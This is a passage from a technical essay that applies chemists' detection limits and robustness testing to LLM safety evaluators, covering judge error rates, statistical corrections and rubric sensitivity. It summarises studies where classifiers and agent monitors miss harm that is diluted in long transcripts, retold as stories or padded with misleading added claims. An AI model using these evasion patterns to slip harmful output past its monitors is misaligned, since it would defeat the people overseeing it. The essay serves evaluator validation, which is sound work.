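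Wrong labels could explain some of the correlation. If a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. On RewardBench, a more general dataset, the same three judges were right 92% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 3% of the items, the judges would appear to be right 92% of the time and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59, even though they shared no weaknesses.

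Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this for a panel of ten weaker judges, whose own mistakes would outnumber the wrong labels. On the safety dataset, labeling errors could explain the whole correlation only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong. That error rate seems high, though people often disagree about harm.

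*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which its evaluators agreed almost unanimously with each other but contradicted the human labels. An evaluator's accuracy fell to as low as 17% on answers that the other three all got wrong.

Panels can also make a comparison between two models look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes but cover only 100 pairs. In one set of resampled comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time when they treated every vote as independent, and 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

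A panel is more useful if its members have different weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one from three judges, two of which had opposite preferences about answer order. The panel was much less sensitive to the alterations than individual judges were, but apologies and answer order still affected it.

Judges from different companies still use the same method if they all read the same text and assess whether it looks harmful. If nine laboratories had run the nitrogen test on adulterated milk, they would have agreed that it contained enough protein. Running the code in an answer or having a chemist check a recipe is a more independent test. These checks are too slow to run on every output, but a team could run them on a random sample of the answers on which its evaluators agree, including those they all passed.

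## How little harm, and how rare a failure, can the evaluator detect?

An evaluator that responds to harm itself, rather than to features that often accompany it, may still miss harm when there is very little of it. The harm may be a single bad step in a long transcript, or one harmful output among a thousand safe ones. Both cases have an equivalent of the detection limit in chemistry, which is the smallest amount of a substance that a test can reliably detect.

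### The chemist's detection limit

An instrument that measures lead gives a small reading even for pure water, and this reading varies from run to run. Suppose these blank readings average 10 units with a standard deviation of 2. If the laboratory accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it reports lead only when a reading exceeds 13.3 units, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the blank average.

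The detection limit is higher than this decision threshold, because a sample that averages exactly 13.3 units will fall below the threshold half the time. To be caught 95% of the time, a sample has to average 16.6 units, which is the detection limit. That is 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold and 3.29 above the blank.

The chemist Lloyd Currie separated the two quantities in 1968. Until then, chemists used the same words for different things, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*. Currie applied eight published definitions of the detection limit to one radioactivity measurement and got results that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

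The European Medicines Agency's guideline rounds Currie's figure and converts readings into amounts:

detection limit = 3.3σ / S

quantitation limit = 10σ / S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the response, for example across repeated measurements of blanks, and S is the slope of the calibration curve, or how much the reading rises per unit of substance. If σ is 2 units and each microgram of lead per litre adds 4 units to the reading, the detection limit is 3.3 × 2 / 4 = 1.65 micrograms per litre and the quantitation limit is 5 micrograms per litre. At the quantitation limit, the random error is about a tenth of the amount.

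Both formulas assume that the laboratory knows the average blank reading. If it instead measures one blank alongside each sample and subtracts that reading, both measurements contribute error, and Currie's 3.29 becomes 4.65. This problem is much worse for safety evaluators, because teams often estimate the false positive rate from a few hundred examples.

### Faint harm within one item

A yes-or-no evaluator may give no reading from which to calculate σ. The guideline also accepts the more direct approach of testing samples of known concentration to find the lowest level that the method reliably detects. It doesn't require a straight-line response, and it mentions logistic curves for methods whose response is S-shaped.

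A team could do the same with a graded series of answers. Suppose complete instructions for breaking into an account have eight steps. The team writes 100 answers at each level, from no working steps to all eight, and replaces the missing steps with harmless text of similar length. It then fits a curve to the share of answers flagged:

probability of a flag = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

In this formula, x is the number of working steps, a and b are the lower and upper ends of the curve, m is its midpoint and k is its steepness. With a = 2%, b = 98%, m = 3 and k = 1.5, the results would be:

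| Working steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 93% | 97% | 98% |

The curve reaches 95% at about 5.3 steps, so the detection limit is six steps. A validation that used only complete answers would give a true positive rate of 98% and would not show that the evaluator misses four in five answers with two working steps. Those two steps may be all that an attacker lacks. The guideline suggests confirming a calculated limit on independent samples, which here means new answers with about six working steps.

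The series should include several kinds of blank. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark has instructions to treat such replies as harmless, yet it gave them an average harm score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. A detection limit cannot be set when blanks score this close to the maximum.

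Both the length and the content of a text affect detection. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 classifier set-ups on short texts with known labels, surrounded by neutral passages from Wikipedia. They varied the total length and put the labelled text at the start, the end or one of three points in between. The table gives the share of harmful texts that each of five classifiers flagged.

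| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

Across all 15 set-ups, the average fell from 73% to 23%. WildGuard's collapse was partly a formatting failure, since the researchers could not interpret 40% of its outputs at the longest length and counted them as errors. The average true negative rate hardly changed, so a team that tested only safe texts would have missed the decline.

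The researchers also tested whether the classifiers failed because the text was long or because the harmful part was a small share of it. In a control experiment, they filled the whole length with copies of the harmful text. The detection rate fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with neutral filler. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, which makes the share of harmful words a reasonable counterpart to concentration. The classifiers flagged 84% of harmful responses that made up at least half of the text and 34% of those that made up less than 0.5%. Since even the higher figure is below 95%, the average classifier had no detection limit by Currie's standard on this material.

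Cutting a long text into chunks raises the concentration of harmful content in the chunks that contain it. *LongGuard* combined chunking with settings chosen for each length and improved the average result of six classifiers by 22%. But each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team cut a 32,000-word transcript into 64 chunks and the evaluator had an independent 2% false positive rate on each, the evaluator would flag a harmless transcript 73% of the time. A chunked evaluator therefore needs its own validation.

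The problem also affects newer models that monitor agents. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts, and most often when the action is in the middle.

### Does severity need a unit?

Lead can be measured in micrograms, but harm has no natural unit, and judges' scores are a poor substitute. In *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), a jury of language models scored medical answers for seven types of harm. One juror's average score for privacy harm was 2.33 times the jury's average, and another's was 0.13 times, an 18-fold difference. Rescaling each juror's scores by a single factor could not reconcile them, because a third juror's average was 0.40 times the jury's for informational harm but 1.52 times for psychological harm.

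Two errors of the same type can also differ greatly in severity depending on the circumstances, as Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*. Leaving an old prescription out of a patient's summary may do no harm. But if the drug was bleomycin, a cancer treatment, the high oxygen levels used during anaesthesia can cause fatal lung damage even years after the patient took it.

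These are good reasons not to report a detection limit of "0.3 units of harm", but a team can still use the graded series. The series needs only levels that somebody else could reproduce, such as the number of working steps or the share of harmful words. A laboratory reports separate limits for lead and arsenic without needing a common unit for the two. A team could similarly report that its evaluator catches 95% of account-hacking answers with six of eight working steps, though the result would not carry over to answers about self-harm.

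The order of the levels can be wrong, though. If the fourth step is the only difficult one, an answer with that step alone may be more dangerous than an answer with the other seven. The team should therefore vary which steps it removes and ask an expert to rank a sample of the answers.

The available evidence suggests that the σ of a judge that gives graded scores is large compared with one level. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) had a second judge rescore 140 responses. The two judges gave the same harm score 63% of the time and were within one point 97.8% of the time. If both judges contributed equally to these differences, each had a σ of roughly half a point, and 3.3σ would be about 1.5 points, so a response scored one point above harmless might be harmless. But the judges agreed on whether the model had complied for 95% of responses, so they were more dependable for a yes-or-no verdict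 than for small differences in severity.

### Rare failures across many outputs

When an evaluator measures a failure rate, the share of outputs it flags, q, is the reading. The first section's formula links q to the true failure rate p and the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

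The evaluator in the running example catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If it flags 2.88% of all outputs, the estimated harmful share is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, or 1%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It corresponds closely to chemical calibration, with the false positive rate as the blank reading and Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, as the slope S.

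The detection limit follows in the same way as for lead. With 10,000 outputs and a false positive rate of exactly 2%:

1. A model that never fails will receive 200 flags on average.
2. The standard deviation of the flagged share is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 14 flags.
3. The decision threshold is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.0014 = 0.0223, or 223 flags.
4. A model with a failure rate of 0.55% will receive 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.0055 = 0.0248, or 248 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 16.
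5. Since 248 is about 1.6 standard deviations above 223, this model will exceed the threshold about 95% of the time.

The smallest reliably detectable failure rate is therefore about 0.55%. The shortcut 3.3σ / S gives 0.53%, slightly less because it ignores the increase in the standard deviation between steps 2 and 4.

In practice nobody knows the false positive rate exactly. Suppose the team estimated it from 500 safe examples, of which the evaluator flagged 10:

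1. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.0063, over four times the 0.0014 from the outputs themselves.
2. Together, the two sources give √(0.0014² + 0.0063²) = 0.0064.
3. The decision threshold rises to 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.0064 = 0.0306, or 306 flags.
4. Near the detection limit, the combined standard deviation is about 0.0066, so the limit is 1.645 × (0.0064 + 0.0066) / 0.88 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

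The running example, with 288 flags and a true failure rate of 1%, falls between the two thresholds. A team that knew the false positive rate exactly would conclude that the model sometimes fails, but a team that had estimated that rate from 500 examples could not rule out that all 288 flags were false alarms.

Collecting more outputs would hardly help the second team. Even with a million of them, the detection limit would be 2.3%. It needs more safe examples:

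| Safe examples labelled | Labelling time at 30 seconds each | Detection limit with 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 hours | 2.4% |
| 2,000 | 17 hours | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 83 hours | 0.77% |
| False positive rate known exactly | – | 0.55% |

Measuring a rate takes more data than detecting that it isn't zero. If the quantitation limit is the rate at which the standard error is a tenth of the rate, the limit is about 2.2% when the false positive rate is known and 7.3% when it is estimated from 500 examples. In the second case, a corrected rate of 3% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

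A drug company's test for impurities must have a quantitation limit at or below the level the company has to report. A developer that promised to report any failure rate above 0.1% would struggle to meet an equivalent rule. Merely detecting a 0.1% failure rate with this evaluator would take about 280,000 outputs, even if its false positive rate were known exactly.

A better evaluator helps more than a larger set of outputs, especially if it raises fewer false alarms. One that catches 80% of harm but has a false positive rate of 0.1% could detect a failure rate as low as 0.16% in 10,000 outputs, again if that false positive rate is known exactly. If the harm is faint and the outputs are long, so that the original evaluator's true positive rate falls from 90% to 20%, the lowest failure rate it can detect rises from 0.55% to 2.7%.

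The correction can also produce negative rates, which are impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge whose true negative rate on one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A team that gets a negative rate should report it as below the detection limit, not as zero.

### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

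A developer usually wants to show that failures are rarer than some limit, not that they exist. *Noisy but Valid* provides a test for this. It assumes that the model exceeds the limit until the data show otherwise. People label a small set, which the researchers use to estimate the judge's two error rates, and the judge labels a much larger set. The model passes only if the flagged share is below this threshold:

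c = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

- α is the failure rate that the model must stay below.
- α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α is the flagged share expected from a model exactly at that limit.
- n is the number of outputs that the judge labels.
- n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and safe items that people label.

The first term under the root allows for random variation in the large set, and the other two allow for errors in the estimated rates. Fewer human labels make the last two terms larger and the test stricter. The factor 1.645 keeps the risk of false certification, in which a model over the limit passes, at about 5%.

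Suppose the limit is 5%, and the team has 10,000 judged outputs plus human labels for 500 safe and 100 harmful items. For the running example's evaluator, α′ is 6.4% and the threshold is 5.3%. If the team knew the error rates exactly, the threshold would be 6.0%, and more safe models would pass. The paper calls this difference in performance the "oracle gap".

With a limit of 1%, the threshold would be 1.8%. A perfectly safe model would receive false flags on about 2% of its outputs, so it would usually fail. The lowest limit it could pass 95% of the time is about 2.4%, the same as the detection limit. To certify a failure rate below 1% with this evaluator, a developer has to label more safe examples first.

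In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the test kept false certification near the intended 5%. With accurate judges, it also passed more of the models that deserved to pass than a test based on the human labels alone. It is less suitable for very rare failures because the formula relies on a normal approximation. For instance, if the judge wrongly flags none of 500 safe examples, the last term becomes zero, which treats the false positive rate as known to be zero. The rate could still be 0.6% (the upper 95% confidence bound). The paper suggests exact binomial bounds for such cases. *Revisiting Currie* notes that radiation laboratories, which now often have detectors with almost no background, can also calculate exact limits instead of using the older formulas.

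The test treats the human labels as correct. *Noisy but Valid* acknowledges that this is a problem for subjective judgements such as safety.

### Correcting the rate, or predicting and adjusting

Prediction-powered inference, the correction described earlier, doesn't require the judge's error rates. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

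With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best weight and prove that, in large samples, even the original method has a smaller random error than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The formulas give these margins of error for the running example's evaluator with 10,000 outputs, 500 of which people chose at random and labelled:

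| Method | 1% of outputs harmful | 20% of outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.87 points | ±3.51 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.47 points | ±2.03 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.30 points | ±1.84 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.75 points | ±1.76 points |

At 1%, the best weight is only 0.30, and the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth about as much as 180 extra human labels. *Noisy but Valid* also found that tests based on prediction-powered inference usually outperformed its own, especially with poor judges. The paper accepts this weaker performance because its test shows how good the judge is.

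These comparisons assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the outputs. If the team has added harmful items, prediction-powered inference can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the true rate of harm is 1% but half the labelled items are harmful. The evaluator would flag 46% of the labelled items, which is 4 points too few, so the method would add 4 points to the raw estimate of 2.88% and give 6.88%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 1%, because neither of the evaluator's error rates depends on prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The threshold in *Noisy but Valid* has the same advantage, since it also uses only the two error rates.

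Using a judge can still give a less precise estimate than using the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise. By their formula, the running example's evaluator helps only if more than about 3% of outputs are harmful. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

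The main risk of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the evaluator's error rates may differ between models. If its false positive rate is 2% on the old model and 3% on the new one, a new model that never fails will appear to have a failure rate of (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a small J magnifies this kind of error. In a case study on exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. Using shared error rates made the comparison favour the wrong model with high confidence.

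Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing anything between them, which uses up much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save. PPI++ is therefore the best choice for a random labelled sample of the model's own outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction and the *Noisy but Valid* test are useful when the labelled set contains added harmful items, provided the team has checked that the error rates apply to that model.

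### "No failures found"

A report that a test found no failures should always include a detection limit, because finding none in 50 outputs is much weaker evidence than finding none in 50,000. For example, *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgements, found no sign that one effect was related to who would be harmed. It also reported that it could have detected only a difference of about 0.40 or more on a yes-or-no measure, so readers know that a substantial difference may remain.

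The detection limit is simplest to calculate when there are no false alarms. For a radiation detector with no background, NIST gives Currie's exact result of 3 counts, because a source that produces 3 counts on average will produce at least one 95% of the time. By the same reasoning, a perfect evaluator that found no failures in 1,000 outputs would have a detection limit of 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

A real evaluator nearly always flags something. With a false positive rate of 2%, it would flag about 200 of 10,000 safe outputs, so "no failures found" would normally mean that people had read the flagged outputs and judged them all harmless. This review makes the test much more sensitive because it separates real failures from false alarms. The detection limit becomes 3 / (0.90 × 10,000) = 0.03%, compared with 2.4% for the uncorrected count and 500 safe examples. At thirty seconds each, reading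 200 outputs takes less than two hours.

Reviewing flags also improves the estimate when there are failures. In the running example, reviewers would confirm 90 of the 288 flags. Dividing 90 by the true positive rate, 0.90, gives an estimate of 100 harmful outputs, or 1%. The margin is about 0.2 points if the team measured the true positive rate on 100 harmful examples. This estimate is much more precise than any in the table above and needs fewer human labels.

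However, the detection limit then depends heavily on the true positive rate, which the team can't measure from the flagged outputs. If reviewers wrongly dismissed a third of the real failures, the limit would rise from 0.03% to 0.05%. Long outputs could raise it more. If the true positive rate were 15%, like Llama Guard 3's on the longest texts in *LongGuard*, the limit would be 0.2%, six times the reported figure. The team should therefore report the detection limit for rare failures with the severity and length of the examples on which it measured the true positive rate.

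## Does the verdict stay the same when only the run, the settings or the wording changes?

The detection limits above treat an evaluator's error rates as fixed. In practice, its verdict on the same harm can change for several reasons, and each needs its own experiment:

| What changes | What stays the same | Laboratory term |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | The response and the whole procedure | Repeatability |
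| The procedure, such as the rubric's wording, the order of two answers or a model setting | The response | Robustness |
| The style or language of the response | The harm and the procedure | Matrix effect |

Tests of repeatability and robustness need no human labels, because they compare the evaluator's verdicts with each other. But when a test changes the style of the wording, people must at least confirm that the harm is still the same.

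### Repeated runs

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, so repeated runs should give identical verdicts, and they nearly do. Biskupski and Kleber had 36 judges (12 models with three prompts each) label the same 534 items five times at temperature 0. Most of the items tested whether the judge could spot harmful or otherwise unwanted content. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every judge.

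Agreement of 95.5% between two runs can still be too low when harm is rare. Over 10,000 outputs, 450 verdicts would differ, although only 100 outputs in the running example are harmful. Everyday traffic probably contains fewer borderline items than a test set, so fewer verdicts should differ in practice.

Higher temperatures make graded scores much less stable. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 points at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. By the 3.3σ rule, this variation alone would put the detection limit at about 0.2, 1.9 and 3.3 points. The judge's average scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, so a team that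 checked only the ranking would have missed the instability.

An evaluation's results can change between runs even when its judge is consistent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) re-judged saved answers five times and found the judge's verdicts stable. But when the same four models answered the 200 prompts again, their safety ranking changed, even though they were meant to choose the most likely word each time. To detect this variation, the team has to generate new answers as well as repeat the judging.

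### A repeatable judge can still be biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of repeatability so far. It covers 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments, all collected at temperature 0. The judges are general-purpose ones that choose the better of two answers, not safety evaluators.

A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so a judge needs more than repeatable verdicts. On the benchmark MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 (1 is perfect agreement, corrected for chance), but it also had the highest position bias of the 21 judges, at 0.192. The researchers showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and defined position bias as how far the share of wins for one position was from one half. Gemini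 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

Qwen's position bias of 0.192 is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, that Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs when the order was reversed. If Qwen always named a winner, its position bias could be at most 0.095, half of that share. Ties may account for the difference. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and it is already high. On the harder benchmark JudgeBench, it rose to 36.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed only about 2% of their verdicts.

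Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar chance-corrected measure, alongside raw agreement and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correctness.
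5. If reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The data support the fourth step well, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The fifth step is oddly narrow because it would not cover a judge with a reliability of 0.94 and a position bias of 0.19. The limit on bias should therefore apply to every judge.

The protocol would also need changes to suit safety evaluators. Most of them label one response at a time, so there is no second response to swap positions with, though a team could reverse the order in which the rubric defines "harmful" and "safe". Kappa falls when harm is rare, so the false positive and false negative rates are a better main result. The repeated runs should use the same temperature the team uses in practice. The biggest omission is a test of the rubric's wording, which the study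 held fixed.

The reasoning behind the first step is also weaker than it looks. The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people on 84.9% of items but had a kappa of only 0.511. The paper attributes gaps like this to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because there are three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie). But that would give a much higher kappa:

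(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

Even if chance agreement were one half, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the 84.9% leaves out items that people labelled as ties, while kappa seems to include them. If 15% of the human labels were ties and the judge never gave one, its agreement over all items would be 72%, chance agreement would be 42.5%, and kappa would be 0.52, close to the published figure. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same judge's agreement of 95.6% and kappa of 0.898 differ by roughly as much as the correction for chance would produce. Correcting for chance is still sensible, but most of the 34-point gap on MT-Bench may come from comparing two different sets of items.

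### Seven factors in eight runs

Answer order is only one part of the procedure. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as the combination of model version, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser and serving system, and treats the judge as new if any of these changes. Getting precise results for each part separately takes many runs.

Chemists have the same problem, and many test for it with a design by the statistician W. J. Youden. This is usually called a ruggedness test, but it measures what the ICH guideline calls robustness. *Micellar Electrokinetic Chromatographic Study of the Separation of an Aromatase Inhibitor* explains that ICH uses "robustness" to mean resistance to small, deliberate changes in the method itself. USP has used "ruggedness" to mean resistance to differences outside the written method, such as another day, instrument or laboratory.

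The design tests seven factors in eight runs. In *Fatty Acids in Dry Beans (Phaseolus vulgaris L.)*, for example, the factors included the mass of the sample, the heating system and the volume of solvent. Each factor has a normal setting (+) and an altered one (−). For a judge, a team could run the same 1,000 outputs through eight versions of the procedure and count the flags. The counts here are invented:

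| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 290 |
| 2 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 256 |
| 3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 240 |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 294 |
| 5 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 348 |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 314 |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 310 |
| 8 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 348 |

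To find the effect of a factor, the team subtracts the average of the four runs where it is altered from the average of the four where it is normal. For factor A, this is 270 − 330 = −60. In each group, every other factor is at its normal setting twice and its altered setting twice, so the other factors' effects cancel out.

| Factor | Normal setting | Altered setting | Effect on flags |
|---|---|---|---|
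| A: rubric wording | Original | Paraphrase | −60 |
| B: order of definitions | "Harmful" first | "Safe" first | +4 |
| C: explanation | Before the verdict | After the verdict | −6 |
| D: temperature | 0 | 0.5 | +2 |
| E: reasoning effort | Medium | Low | −4 |
| F: longest response accepted | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens | +40 |
| G: serving system | Usual provider | Another provider | +4 |

In the bean study, an effect counts as important if it is larger than √2 times the method's standard deviation, which is twice the standard error of a difference between two averages of four runs. If repeated runs of the judge have a standard deviation of 5 flags, the limit is about 7, and only the wording and the cut-off have effects larger than that. With seven factors, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit by luck is roughly 28%, so the team should repeat the test for any factor that exceeds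 it.

Changing one factor at a time would also take eight runs, one normal and seven altered. But each effect would compare two single runs instead of two averages of four, so its standard error would be twice as large.

The drawback is that the design assumes the factors act separately. In the table, D is + exactly when A and B have the same sign, so if the order of definitions mattered only with the paraphrased rubric, some of that effect would look like an effect of temperature. Judges do have such interactions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, but that longer prompts reduced the overrating. For highly variable tests on living organisms, *A bioassay method validation framework for laboratory and semi-field tests* recommends changing one factor at a time.

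Using only eight runs saves a lot of time when each takes a day of laboratory work. Running a judge is much quicker, so a team could try all 128 combinations of the seven factors, ideally within a few days in case the provider updates the model. The eight-run design is still a good first screen. The team should also record how many individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

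### How much the rubric's wording matters

A design with two settings per factor is weaker when one of the factors is wording, because a rubric can be paraphrased in countless ways. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts based on the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to score six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers scored harmful for three of the models. The first three columns come from prompts that differ only in phrasing.

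| Model tested | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Range over all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 13.3–37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 18.7% | 4.8–21.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.2–5.2% |

A team that compared wordings 1 and 2 would have concluded that its judge was robust. DeepSeek V3's full range was 24.2 points (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 28.7). The wording also changed comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both scored 3.9% with wording 1, but 5.2% and 12.1% with wording 3.

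Most of the 12-point variation in the six models' average harmful rate comes from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. These requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, which is enough to account for about 10 of the 12 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is still large relative to an average rate of 5.5%.

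Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the study can't show which prompt was the most accurate. A chemist whose method is sensitive to temperature can specify 40 °C and control it tightly. A team should also fix the exact text of its rubric, but the comparison with chemistry is weaker here because fixing the text only makes the result repeatable. If two reasonable phrasings of one definition give 13% and 33%, the definition doesn't settle what counts as harm, and the team needs to clarify it and check the disputed items against human labels.

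Other results are more reassuring. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models as judges of whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, with three levels of prompt detail and two of reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5% and did not change with lower reasoning effort. However, the judges were given the correct answers, which safety evaluators seldom have. The researchers also treated a verdict as true whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on it, so the accuracy partly measures agreement among judges.

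Accuracy also did not reflect changes in the kind of error. The share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. For a judge that is wrong 3.5% of the time, a 56-point shift would move the reported rate by almost 4 points with no change in accuracy. A robustness test should therefore track how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which describes a toolkit for such tests, found no judge set-up that was robust in every test.

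### The same harm in a different style

In an early test of changes to the response itself, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses, 50 of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the responses in each style. Evaluators missed harmful responses most often when they were rewritten as stories. The table gives false negative rates, with exact 95% confidence intervals based on the 50 harmful responses.

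| Evaluator | Original | Retold as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% (5–24%) | 36% (23–51%) |
| ShieldGemma | 50% (36–64%) | 70% (55–82%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% (0.5–14%) | 2% (0.1–11%) |
| WildGuard | 2% (0.1–11%) | 12% (5–24%) |

The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18 on the same 50 responses. The intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, but using the same responses makes the comparison stronger. The evidence for a real change would be weakest if the stories had corrected all 6 original misses and caused 18 new ones, and even then a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six could more easily be due to chance.

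The stories also lowered the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate from 22% to 14%, so it flagged fewer answers, both harmful and harmless. If 20% of a model's answers were harmful, the classifier would flag 35% of them all in the original style but 24% if the model gave the same answers as stories, making the model look safer when its answers were just as harmful. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberately manipulating an output could make some evaluators miss every harmful example.

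Newer evaluators differ widely. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short passages to 600 replies, leaving the original text intact, and counted how often eight evaluators changed a correct verdict. They also ran most of the evaluators three times on the unaltered replies to see how often the verdicts changed anyway, which is essential for judging whether the additions had an effect. DeepSeek's judge changed up to 3.5% of its verdicts after an addition, but its verdicts also varied between runs on 4.8% of the unaltered replies, so the additions may have had no effect.

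Passages that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of the other language models'. Passages that also made a new claim had larger effects. The worst made GPT-4o-mini pass 58 of the 291 harmful replies it had caught (19.9%, 95% confidence interval 15–24%), and another made Llama Guard 4 pass 12.3% of the harmful replies it had caught. No passage changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than that model's run-to-run disagreement.

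Taking the majority of three runs lowered GPT-4o-mini's 19.9% only to 18.2%, because repetition removes random errors and these were mostly systematic. A shorter rubric that told the same model to ignore tone and framing lowered the figure to 1.7%. The rubric's wording can therefore determine how sensitive a judge is to style, so a team that changes its rubric should repeat its style tests.

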